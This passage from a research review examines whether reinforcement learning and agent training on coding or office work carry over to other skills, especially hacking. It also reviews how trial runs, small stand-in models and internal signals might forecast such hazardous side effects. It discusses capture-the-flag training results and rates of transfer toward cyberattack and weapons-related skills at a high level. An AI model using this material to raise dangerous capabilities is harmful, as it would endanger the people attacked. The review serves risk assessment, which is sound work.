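Cheng, Huang and colleagues argue that RL mainly changes how a model goes about a problem. To look for such changes, they collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before the mathematics training and another 16 after it. Another language model then grouped the answers by "reasoning route", the main method behind each answer. For example, simplifying an equation is a different route from searching through every possible case. Two attempts at the same method count as one route, even if one attempt contains an arithmetic mistake.

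After training, the average number of routes the model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model had divided its 16 answers among three methods, and all 16 of the trained model's answers used one of those three.

But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method found in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. For one question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions in a text, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is faster and repeatedly halves the list left to search.

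This does not show that RL taught the model those routes. If the base model uses a route 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of 16 answers will use it. Two batches of answers from an unchanged model would also differ, so some of the 12.7% would have appeared without training.

The researchers' mathematical account divides an answer into two stages. Given a problem x, the model picks a strategy z and then uses it to produce an answer y:

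P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

RL rewards correct answers, so it favours every strategy that works on the training problems. These preferences carry over to other problems to the extent that the model's internal representations of those problems resemble its representations of the training problems. In this account, the overlap is a number that measures this similarity for each pair of problems.

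To find out what happens on an outside problem, take each strategy and add up the overlaps of all the training problems it solves. If training continues for long enough, only the strategies with the highest total survive, and they keep the relative proportions they had in the base model. The chance that the trained model picks a strategy that works on the outside problem is then

P(valid strategy after RL) = p(S ∩ M) / p(S)

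Here S is the set of surviving strategies, M is the set that works on the outside problem, S ∩ M contains the strategies in both, and p is the base model's probability of choosing a strategy from a given set.

Suppose that on some outside problem the base model uses strategy A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%, and that only A works. The base model therefore succeeds 10% of the time, assuming it always carries out A correctly. The result of RL depends on which strategies survive:

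| Strategies that training favours | Calculation | Success after RL |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 / (10 + 30) | 25% |
| A only | 10 / 10 | 100% |
| B and C | 0 / (30 + 60) | 0% |

The model needn't learn anything new in any of these cases. It only has to change how often it uses methods it already had.

The outcome can depend on small details of the training data. Suppose A and B both solve two training problems, whose overlaps with the outside problem are 0.6 and 0.3, and C solves neither. A and B tie at 0.9, so both remain and success rises to 25%. If the training data also includes a problem with an overlap of 0.1 that B solves and A does not, B's total becomes 1.0, A eventually disappears, and success falls to zero.

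That could take a long time. In the researchers' equations, when training multiplies the odds on a training problem by some factor, it multiplies the odds on the outside problem by that factor raised to the power of the overlap. With an overlap of 0.1, if training cuts A's odds against B on the added problem by a factor of 1,000, A's odds on the outside problem fall by a factor of 1,000^0.1, or about 2. Success would then be about 14%, still better than the original 10%. The same run could look helpful at an early checkpoint and harmful at a later one. Li and colleagues saw such a reversal when they trained an instruction-tuned model on logic puzzles. Its Countdown score improved at first but ended at 2%, down from 24% before training, though they suspect the puzzles' fixed format was the cause.

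On this account, SFT also causes more forgetting because it favours only the strategies in the worked examples, while RL favours every strategy that solves the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained both models on 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse on all 14 outside tests and Qwen on ten, perhaps because the solutions were closer to what Qwen already tended to write. Format may have contributed to these declines too, since after SFT both models scored zero on a test of yes-or-no judgements, where even guessing should do better.

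These results depend on strong assumptions. The model must choose from a fixed list of strategies, and its internal representations of problems must not change during training. It must be able to fit all the training problems without learning from one interfering with learning from another. Training must run to its limit, with a very small penalty for moving away from the base model. Without any penalty, the account predicts that the model will keep only the working strategies it already used most often. Huan and colleagues and Cheng, Hao and colleagues both trained without this penalty, so the formula does not strictly apply to their experiments.

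Finally, the formula gives the chance that the model picks a strategy that works, not the chance that it also carries it out correctly. The two are equal only if the model executes every valid strategy perfectly. Otherwise, a forecaster also needs to know each strategy's success rate and whether training will change it.

### Does RL add skills or bring out existing ones?

If RL can only make a model more consistent at things it could already do, a developer could look for dangerous side effects before training by giving the base model many attempts at a hazardous test. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* supported the premise, finding that RL improved success on the first attempt but that base models caught up with or overtook the trained models when both had many attempts.

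Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that this happens on some tests but not others. They gave each model 1,024 attempts at every question, including questions from BoxNet, a puzzle in which the model must plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets.

| Test and model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet, Qwen | Mathematics | 3.8% to 9.9% | 34% to 51% |
| BoxNet, Qwen | Mathematics and code | 3.8% to 11.2% | 34% to 67% |
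| BoxNet, Gemma | Mathematics | 9.1% to 7.3% | 16% to 30% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen | Mathematics | 15.7% to 33.5% | 90% to 83% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen | Mathematics | 12.0% to 24.0% | 77% to 83% |
| CodeContests, Qwen | Mathematics and code | 19.7% to 31.6% | 63% to 60% |

The BoxNet results are side effects, since neither training set contained BoxNet puzzles. After training, Gemma succeeded less often overall but solved nearly twice as many of the 100 puzzles at least once. It failed one puzzle all 1,024 times before training and solved it 749 times after. A developer who ran the same test before training would have seen no sign that Gemma could solve that puzzle.

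The CodeContests result shows the opposite risk. Training on code made Qwen more reliable at programming, yet the model stopped solving 22 of the 377 problems and began solving only 12 new ones. The base model had solved one of the 22 in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but every program the trained model wrote for it was too slow.

The AIME changes are much weaker evidence. Each contest has only 30 questions, and each change depends on two of them. Most of those questions had between one and three correct answers in 1,024 attempts, so chance could easily explain the changes.

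Even the BoxNet gains do not prove that RL added a skill, because RL may have only made the model use an existing strategy more often. If the base model used a successful strategy once in 10,000 attempts, its Pass@1024 would be about 10%. If RL raised that rate to once in 100, Pass@1024 would be almost 100%. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 0.3%.

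Cheng, Hao and colleagues think that RL brings out existing ability in some subjects and teaches new ability in others. After they used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model on all six domains, its base model overtook it on AIME 2024 when each had 64 attempts per problem, which suggests that RL had mostly brought out existing mathematical ability. The trained model stayed ahead on Zebra puzzles, which the initial training probably covered less. But the RL training set included Zebra puzzles, so that gain was intended and is little evidence about side effects.

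The answer also depended on how testers sampled from the model. Making its choice of words more random improved its score when it had many attempts, so a model may still have some of the ability it appears to lose in training.

The details of the RL algorithm can also affect the direction. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two algorithms on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The standard one raised the model's average accuracy on AIME 2025 from 23.5% to 28.6% but lowered its Pass@64 from 63.3% to 56.7%. The paper's modified version, which restrains changes to words the model was already confident about, raised average accuracy to 33.8% and Pass@64 to 70.0%. The difference in Pass@64 between the two algorithms is only four questions, but it suggests that a forecast made for one algorithm may not hold for another.

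For a developer, the dispute over whether RL creates new skills or strengthens existing ones may matter less than whether testing can reveal a skill in time. A strategy that a model uses once in 10,000 attempts already exists in some sense, but it would probably not show up in an ordinary test.

### What a forecaster would need to know

To apply the strategy account to hacking, a developer would need to know which strategies work on a hazardous test, how often the base model uses each one, and which ones the planned training would reward. The developer can estimate all three, at least roughly, by sampling many of the base model's answers to both the hazardous test and the training problems, grouping them by strategy, and checking which succeed. If the base model occasionally writes a working exploit by a method that also solves ordinary bug-fixing tasks, the developer has some reason to expect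 that training on bug fixing will make the model better at writing exploits.

The overlaps are harder to obtain. They describe how the model relates one problem to another internally, and they are fixed in the account, although real training changes a model's internal representations. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used the account to interpret results they already had. It fits the opposite movements of Qwen and Gemma, but with a suitable choice of overlaps it could fit many other patterns too. A stronger test would be to estimate the overlaps from the base model, publish the predicted direction for each outside test, and only then start the training.

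An account that covers only the choice of strategy also leaves out improvements in execution. A model might already know that a certain kind of flaw is exploitable but fail to write code that exploits it. Practice at programming could help it write that code without changing how often it chooses to try. Such an account could therefore miss gains like Mythos Preview's in building exploits.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to frontier models. Tan and colleagues trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the other experiments used models with 32 billion or fewer, and most runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Cheng, Huang and colleagues extended two runs to 350 steps and found that early scores predicted later ones less reliably for coding and planning than for mathematics.

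None of the experiments measured a hazardous skill. GPQA-Diamond comes closest to measuring the knowledge behind biological and chemical risks, and the same mathematics training raised Qwen's score on it and lowered Gemma's. Single-answer tests also miss much of what hacking involves, because an intruder has to act, observe the result and adjust over many steps.

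## Does training agents on coding or office work carry over to other work, including hacking?

An agent is a model that acts over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser and adjusting to what happens. Hacking is this kind of work, so experiments on training agents should be a better guide to hacking ability than experiments on training models to give single answers.

The results are mixed. Narrow training made agents worse at other work in one set of experiments, but training on varied office tasks made them better at software engineering in another. In the closest published test of transfer from coding to hacking, training on coding made models worse at hacking, though the models were small and the drop may mostly reflect a formatting problem. No published experiment appears to have trained some copies of an agent on software engineering and others on different work,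 then compared how well they hack.

### Training in a single environment

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one environment at a time and tested it in three others. All four environments are text-based. The agent does household chores in ALFWorld, finds a product that matches a request in WebShop, pushes a box to a target in the puzzle Sokoban, and carries out simulated laboratory experiments in SciWorld. Each run lasted 150 steps of RL, and the researchers repeated each run three times.

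The original model almost always failed in WebShop and SciWorld, so RL had few successes to reinforce. In one set of runs, the researchers therefore began with SFT on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. RL then raised success in every environment used for training but lowered it in every other environment. The last column of the table gives the average change across the three outside environments, in percentage points.

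| Training environment | Characters per description | Steps per attempt | Change in that environment | Average change outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |

Liu and colleagues connect the smaller losses to how much information the agent has to process at each step and how long its plans have to be. They measure the first by the length of the description the agent receives, and the second by the number of steps in an attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps. Sokoban is high on both, while SciWorld combines long plans with moderately long descriptions. ALFWorld has sparse descriptions, and WebShop needs only short plans.

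With four environments, many other properties would fit the ranking equally well, and three of the four step counts are within two steps of each other. The model might also forget less when it learns less, since SciWorld had both the smallest gain and the smallest loss. To check this, the researchers trained the model for longer on Sokoban, until its gain there reached 68 points, more than its gain on ALFWorld. It still kept its other skills better than it did after training on ALFWorld.

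Surface similarity between tasks predicted transfer poorly. In both ALFWorld and SciWorld, an agent must find and use objects in a set of rooms, yet training on ALFWorld lowered success on SciWorld from 18% to 10%. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, lowered it only to 13%.

The researchers then changed one of the two properties. In about half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details to the descriptions, such as the colour of a wall, and left the tasks and rewards alone. They did this for ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, starting from the model with the SFT stage and from another without it. In all six comparisons, total success outside the training environment was 6% to 33% higher with the added details. (The paper gives larger percentages for three of the comparisons, but they don't match its individual scores.) This is stronger evidence than the ranking, because only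 the descriptions changed. But all six totals were still below their levels before RL, so the added details only made the losses smaller. Nobody ran an equivalent test for the length of plans.

Earlier training also affected which skills the model kept through later RL. After RL on Sokoban, success on WebShop fell by 56% of its starting value in the model without the SFT stage, but by 11% in the model whose SFT had included WebShop. Skills that the SFT left out became more fragile. After RL on WebShop, success on Sokoban fell by 36% in the model with the SFT stage and hardly changed in the model without it. If hazardous skills follow the same pattern, hacking ability would decline less during later training in a model that had already trained on security work.

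### From office work to software engineering

A larger experiment found gains rather than losses. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained the 122-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks. The tasks covered 27 kinds of work, including spreadsheets, scheduling and web research, but no software engineering. In a typical task, the agent might gather a company's software contracts, compare the cost of each product with how much people use it, and recommend which contracts to renew.

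The model rarely completed such tasks at first, so it was trained to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. It was then trained with RL, making eight attempts at each task and receiving credit for each requirement it met.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks kept out of the training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many software tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
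| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions correctly) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing issues in software projects) | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The 5.8-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is about 42 of its 731 tasks. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, so it must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved.

Ritchie and colleagues credit the transfer to four behaviours that long tasks require in any subject:

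- Goal formation means choosing the right thing to do next. In one software task, the trained model reused functions that the project already had, while the original model wrote its own and got the details wrong.
- State construction means building an accurate picture of the situation. The original model threw away spreadsheet values because they came from formulas, while the trained model reopened the file and recovered them.
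- Goal stability means keeping to the main requirements while solving a smaller problem. When planning a student's courses, the original model noted that one course broke the rules, then added it anyway while repairing an overloaded semester.
- Verification means checking the result against the world. The original model inspected a list of 44 library books without asking whether the list was complete.

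Some statistics from all 731 software tasks fit this account. The model ran a formal test in 73% of attempts, up from 38%. It also reread less and added an average of 112 lines to a project, down from 416. There was no such measure for goal stability.

The examples are weaker evidence than the statistics because the researchers drew them from 103 tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed. Almost any successful attempt will look better planned and checked than a failed one. The statistics avoid this problem but don't establish that the four behaviours caused the gain. The comparison is also between the original model and the final one, after both stages of training, so the model may have copied some of its habits from Kimi K2.6.

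Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model and one training run, and did not vary the task features to see which mattered. They also did not train a comparison model on an equal amount of software engineering or anything else, so almost any long training might have produced part of the gain. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data and so benefits if customers believe that such data has broad effects.

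Several differences might explain why skills outside the training domain rose here but fell in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The Surge AI model was much larger, and it trained on many kinds of task instead of one. Its successful attempts also usually involved 30 to 40 rounds of tool use and a lot of information. Liu and colleagues associate roughly these properties with smaller losses. No experiment has separated these explanations.

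If the result holds up, a developer who trains a model on office work instead of coding to limit its hacking ability might still improve its coding, and possibly its hacking, though Ritchie and colleagues did not test hacking.

### Which practice helps other coding tasks

Even within software engineering, training on one task can worsen performance on another. In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B trained on different collections of worked examples. SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith consist of issues to fix in software projects. Their own collection, also called Hybrid-Gym, has four simpler tasks: finding a function from a description, finding the code behind a reported issue, finding everything that a function calls, and rewriting a deleted function.

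| Training examples | Fixing issues | Writing tests | Building libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| SWE-Gym | 20.6% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| SWE-smith | 40.2% | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| Hybrid-Gym | 32.4% | 16.9% | 13.5% |

Two of the three issue-fixing collections made the model worse at writing tests. Training on Hybrid-Gym improved all three skills, although none of its tasks required any of them. With a smaller model, 500 examples of finding functions raised the issue-fixing score from 1.8% to 12.8%, while 491 examples of fixing issues raised it only to 10.6%.

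Xie and colleagues had already broken successful attempts into steps such as exploring the project, reasoning and writing code. Issue fixing, test writing and library building used these steps in similar proportions, often with the same commands. Yet training on issue fixing lowered two of the test-writing scores, so shared steps did not ensure transfer. Predictions of hacking skill based on the steps that hacking shares with coding could be wrong for the same reason.

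The researchers then varied the training examples and measured the effect on 50 easier issues. Performance fell sharply when the examples had the model describe its plan in a message instead of writing it into a file. Training on short, self-contained programs barely improved performance on whole projects, even when the model used the same tools for both. Longer examples helped more than shorter ones. Training on the same projects that appeared in the test gave no extra benefit.

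One failure came from the format of the training examples, not their subject or difficulty. In some examples written by o3-mini, the reasoning and the tool calls were in separate turns. After training on these, the student model stopped calling tools at all. The same examples became useful when the researchers joined each piece of reasoning to the action that followed it.

So a developer who knows only that a training run involves coding can't predict its effect even on other coding tasks. These results come from SFT, and with RL, transfer may depend less on the choice of coding tasks. Training on short programs did not transfer, which is also a reason for caution about the experiments on single answers, since most of them used short programming problems.

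### From coding to hacking, and back

The nearest thing to a direct test comes from Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*. They took SWE-agent-LM, a pair of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that other researchers had fine-tuned for software engineering, and gave them 323 capture-the-flag challenges. Converting the percentages into numbers of challenges shows where the larger model fell behind:

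| Collection | Challenges | Model without the software training | Model with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (high-school level) | 91 | 62 | 31 |
| NYU CTF Bench (university level) | 192 | 9 | 8 |
| Cybench (professional level) | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 323 | 75 (23.2%) | 41 (12.7%) |

The smaller software-trained model solved no challenges at all, compared with 35 for its counterpart.

*Cyber-Zero* labels the counterparts as general Qwen2.5 models, but the same group's later paper, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), lists identical scores under the coding versions of Qwen2.5, the models SWE-agent-LM started from. If the later label is right, the scores compare the same models before and after training.

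Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the skills needed for debugging do not transfer to cybersecurity. But in the smaller model's attempts, they found failures to follow instructions, apparently because the model had adapted too closely to its software tasks. Nearly all of the larger model's losses were on the easiest challenges, where such failures can lower the score most because the model would otherwise solve more of them.

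The researchers then trained every model on the same 9,464 examples of hacking challenges, and the gap almost disappeared. The larger software-trained model reached 26.3% and its counterpart 27.9%, while the smaller pair reached 16.7% and 16.8%. This supports the idea that format had caused much of the loss, although so much direct practice might also have retaught a skill the models had lost. The result also counts against a hidden benefit, because the software-trained models should have finished ahead of their counterparts if they had gained useful hacking ability that poor formatting concealed.

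This is one experiment with small models, and its software training was SFT. Zhuo and colleagues mention SWE-RL, a method that trains software agents with RL, but did not test it on hacking. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison, also found no dependable benefit, since coding-oriented training sometimes improved a model's results in hacking contests and sometimes made them much worse.

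Direct practice has a much clearer effect. In the CTF-Dojo paper, training on only 486 examples of successful hacking attempts raised Qwen3-32B's score on the same three collections from 22.0% to 31.9%. Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format, since the examples were produced with the same agent software used in the test. If a few hundred examples can have this effect, a small number of security tasks in a large coding dataset might affect hacking ability more than all the ordinary coding tasks around them. A developer would need to check for such tasks before calling any improvement in hacking a side effect.

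There is a little evidence that security training carries over to other work. *CVE-Factory* (2026) describes training Qwen3-32B on tasks built from more than 1,000 known vulnerabilities. On Terminal-Bench, a test of general command-line work, the trained model solved four more security tasks than before, three more debugging tasks and two more tasks that involved training a model, though these numbers are very small.

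In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to add features to software without introducing security flaws. After training, the model produced working code for 28.0% of 186 Python tasks, up from 12.9%, and code that was both working and secure for 5.9%, up from 2.1%. These results measure the ability to write secure code, not the ability to attack other people's code. Their results for a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, are more informative about the link between coding and security. It produced working code for 84% of the tasks but secure code for only 22%. The instructions did not mention the security risks, so the model may have known how to find the flaws but not looked for them.

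These results don't rule out strong transfer in frontier models. An attack usually requires many steps to succeed, so small improvements at each step can greatly improve the overall success rate. Suppose an exploit has ten steps and a model completes each one independently with the same probability. At 50% per step, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. At 70% it succeeds in about 3% of attempts, and at 90% in about 35%. Better coding could therefore greatly improve a strong model's hacking while having almost no visible effect on a weak model's. This would fit both the flat results for small models and Claude Mythos Preview's sudden success with Firefox exploits, but no one has tested it by giving models of different strengths the same coding practice.

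### Shared steps and specialist knowledge

Researchers who expect coding to carry over to hacking usually point to similarities between the two. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) identifies reasoning about how systems fail as the ability that attacking and defending agents share. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that finding and exploiting vulnerabilities resembles software development, and that many attacks depend more on general reasoning than on memorised exploits. These arguments don't measure whether training on coding improves hacking.

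Agents can be good at coding but much weaker at hacking, as scores collected by Zhuo, Ding and colleagues show. In early 2026, the best agents solved 78.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a standard software engineering test, but reproduced only 28.9% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym and completed 12.5% of the attacks in another test. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym a few months later, so strong coding ability may have come first and hacking ability followed. It is equally possible that both rose as the models became more capable in general.

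*When Skills Don't Help* (2026) tested whether written security procedures helped an agent with 15 hacking challenges. Without them, the agent succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts. With them, its success rate was 8.9 percentage points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers compare this with an earlier benchmark in which written procedures added 4.5 points to software engineering scores and 51.9 points to healthcare scores. One explanation is that models already know much of the material on software and security but less of the material on healthcare.

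More specific knowledge did help in the CTF-Dojo experiments, where researchers gave models accounts of how people had solved some of the challenges, with the answers removed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rose from 36.2% to 46.4%, even though fewer than a quarter of the challenges had such an account. The two results are compatible because a description of how to solve a particular challenge is much more useful than general advice.

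Other hazards share less with coding. The table shows how much they might overlap. The middle columns are mostly judgement, because nobody has measured the steps involved in these hazards the way Xie and colleagues measured software tasks.

| Hazard | Steps it shares with coding | What else it needs | Evidence of transfer from coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Reading unfamiliar code, running it, testing hypotheses, persisting after failures | Knowledge of defences and of how to exploit flaws | One small-model experiment with a loss, probably due partly to format |
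| Automated AI research | Writing and debugging training code, running experiments, checking results | Choosing worthwhile questions, judging unclear results | No controlled experiment |
| Biological weapons | Searching for information, planning, keeping track of a long project | Specialist knowledge, laboratory skill, materials | No controlled experiment |
| Chemical weapons | The same general planning skills | Specialist knowledge, laboratory skill, materials | No controlled experiment |

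Of the hazardous capabilities, AI research is probably the most likely to improve directly from training on coding. This is an inference from the nature of the work, since much of AI research is software engineering and a program can check many of the results. The two additional model-training tasks in *CVE-Factory* came after training on security problems, so they provide little evidence about the effects of training on ordinary coding.

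In biology and chemistry, training an agent on coding might help it with the parts of a project done on a computer. Training it on long office tasks might help more, because they involve searching documents and combining the findings. Neither would give a person practical skill at a laboratory bench. SciWorld is not a substitute for hazardous laboratory work, because its laboratory exists only in text and its tasks are not hazardous.

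Harmless and hazardous knowledge may also be harder to separate in cybersecurity than in biology. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tried to make models refuse dangerous requests without losing related knowledge, and had to add extra examples of harmless security material. According to the paper, harmless material is closer to hazardous content in security than in biology, so models would otherwise refuse too much. For the same reason, ordinary software training could strengthen knowledge that attackers use, but the experiment did not test that.

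The most relevant evidence about a coding model's biological and chemical risks is an assessment by Meta. *CWM* (2025) introduces a 32-billion-parameter coding model that did well for its size on software engineering tests. Before releasing it, Meta tested it for cyber, chemical and biological risks and judged that the release was unlikely to increase any of them meaningfully. Meta was comparing the finished model with others already available. Without scores from before the coding training, the assessment can't show whether that training raised or lowered the risks.

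## Can a small trial run predict what the full run will do?

A developer that wants to know how training a model on coding will affect its hacking ability can start with a trial run. It carries out a short or inexpensive version of the planned training, measures the relevant skills and extrapolates to the full run. These forecasts have worked well for skills in the target domain when the full run used about twice as much computation as the trial. They have been less reliable for side effects, and no published experiment appears to have used a trial run to predict a hazardous side effect.

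### Extending the curve of a short run

The simplest trial is the beginning of the full run. The developer trains for a while, tests the model at intervals, fits a curve to the scores and extends it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed an S-shaped curve for RL:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

- C is the amount of computation spent on RL, often in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour).
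- R(C) is the expected score after that much computation.
- R0 is the score before RL.
- A is the ceiling, the score that the model would approach with unlimited computation.
- Cmid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets the steepness. With a larger B, most of the gain comes within a narrower range of computation.

The main alternative is a straight line when the score is plotted against the logarithm of computation:

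R(C) = R0 + b × log(C/Cref)

Here b is the slope and Cref is the amount of computation at which the line reaches R0. Every doubling of computation adds the same number of points, so the line eventually passes 100%.

A curve that levels off and a straight line can look identical in a short trial. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. The table compares this curve with a straight line that has the same height and slope at 1,000 GPU-hours.

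| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2,000 | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 86.1% |

The forecasts differ by a fraction of a point after a doubling, too little for any ordinary test to detect, but by 26 points after a hundredfold increase.

Khatri and colleagues tested their curve by training a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding out 1,000 of them for testing. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the scores up to 100,000. With a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. The method also worked when they trained on mathematics and code together and tested each subject separately.

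The experiments also showed ways a short trial can mislead. Runs that used fewer problems per update looked better early but reached a lower ceiling. Some of these runs stalled on outside tests while still improving on the held-out problems, so a developer who tracked only the target domain would have missed the stall. Some training methods became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

Tan and colleagues fitted a different formula, in which the logarithm of the failure rate falls linearly as the logarithm of computation rises. They used models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to predict how quickly a 72-billion-parameter model would learn mathematics. The formula also fitted the Llama 3 family. But like Khatri and colleagues, they fitted it to results on held-out problems from the training collection, so it describes only the trained domain.

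In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues reported a test that included side effects. For their Qwen runs on mathematics, with and without some code, they fitted both kinds of curve to the scores from the first 200 steps. They then continued the runs to step 350, by which point each had used nearly twice as much computation.

The forecasts for mathematics were accurate, but those for coding and planning were unreliable. Planning was a side effect in both runs, and coding only in the mathematics run. The average of the five tests was also predictable, which could reassure a developer even when an individual skill did not match its forecast.

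The straight line predicted scores better for the run on mathematics alone. In the mixed run, scores on most tests levelled off, so the S-shaped curve predicted them better and the straight line increasingly overestimated them. The first 200 steps gave little indication of which would be more accurate, because both usually fitted those steps about equally well.

The estimated ceilings were even less dependable. For coding in the mathematics run, the best-fitting S-shaped curve had a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. For coding in the mixed run, the ceiling was 48.5% when the researchers measured computation in GPU-hours but 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. If this had been a hacking test with a capability threshold of 40%, the forecast would have crossed the threshold when using GPU-hours but not when using training steps.

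### How far a forecast has to reach

A trial half as long as the full run costs about half as much, so its forecast comes late for a developer deciding whether to start the full run. A trial that costs 1% to 10% as much as the full run requires extrapolating by a factor of 10 to 100.

Developers increase their RL computation by large factors between models. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar jump from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. A developer who used its previous model's run as the trial would therefore also have to extrapolate to about ten times the computation and to a different base model.

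Existing curves are better suited to helping a developer decide, partway through a run, whether to continue. The developer could pause at the halfway point and forecast the second half, but even that forecast would be doubtful for skills outside the target domain.

### Smaller models as stand-ins

A trial run can also use less compute by training a smaller model. But small models often score close to zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.

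In an early study, *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to predict the point at which models begin to do better than chance on a task. Fine-tuning on the task moved this point toward weaker models, and more training examples moved it further. They measured the shift for different numbers of examples, then extrapolated to estimate the point for models given almost none. On four standard tests, the method could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would do better than chance.

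Later work replaced the fine-tuning with hints. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made each problem easier by showing the model part of a worked solution, or by letting a stronger model influence its choice of words. Even weak models then succeeded sometimes. Within the range where scores rise, their formula makes the score depend on a single sum:

β1 × C + β2 × H + β3

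C is now the logarithm of the model's training computation or size, H is the amount of help, and the three β values are fitted to the data. A given amount of help has the same effect as a fixed increase in scale. The researchers fitted the formula to small models at many levels of help, then set H to zero to predict how a large model would do without help.

One forecast covered a thousandfold increase in computation. The large model scored 25.9% on a set of school mathematics problems, and the forecast came within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. But the best results required repeated training. In one set of forecasts, the average error was 3.3 points with several runs for most model sizes, compared with 10.2 with only one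 run for most sizes.

These forecasts cover a much wider range than the RL curves, but they predict how a score changes as models grow, whereas a side effect is the difference in score between two ways of training the same model. To estimate that difference, a developer could train one family of small models on coding and another on office work, forecast the hacking score for each and subtract. If each forecast were typically off by 4.3 points and the errors were unrelated, the estimated difference would typically be off by about 6 points, which is more than the 5-point side effect in the invented example of coding and office work. Some errors might cancel, though, because the two families would have so much in common. The developer would also need worked solutions to the hazardous problems.

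Small models are also harder to train well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used models with 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of larger ones in initial training. They varied the hyperparameters, which are settings such as how strongly each update changes the model. When they tried only four combinations at each model size, they found no usable pattern. With 64, the pattern was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it extrapolated accurately. A developer who skipped this search could mistake the effect of badly chosen settings for an effect of the training domain.

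Even with good settings, loss is easier to predict than skills. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. To avoid assuming a particular curve, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on the histories of publicly available models to predict later scores from earlier ones. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. The network could follow skills that levelled off or declined, but it would probably have little information to predict from if scores for a hazardous skill had stayed at zero.

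A small stand-in model can also miss a side effect altogether. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics hurt performance on logic puzzles mainly in the larger models. A stand-in from another model family is riskier still, because the same training had opposite effects on several skills in Qwen and Gemma.

### Warning signs inside a model

Some researchers look inside a partly trained model for signs of a skill that has not yet appeared in its answers. In the most carefully tested example, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) predicted when very small models would learn to continue repeated text. A model with this skill predicts "B" after "A" if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. Before learning the skill, a model usually develops a component that tracks the preceding word or symbol.

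Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting points. The component formed a median of 975 steps before the skill, or about 15% of the training. Models that formed the component earlier also acquired the skill earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would mean the same order). The models' overall loss predicted this order equally well, but only 50 steps before the skill appeared.

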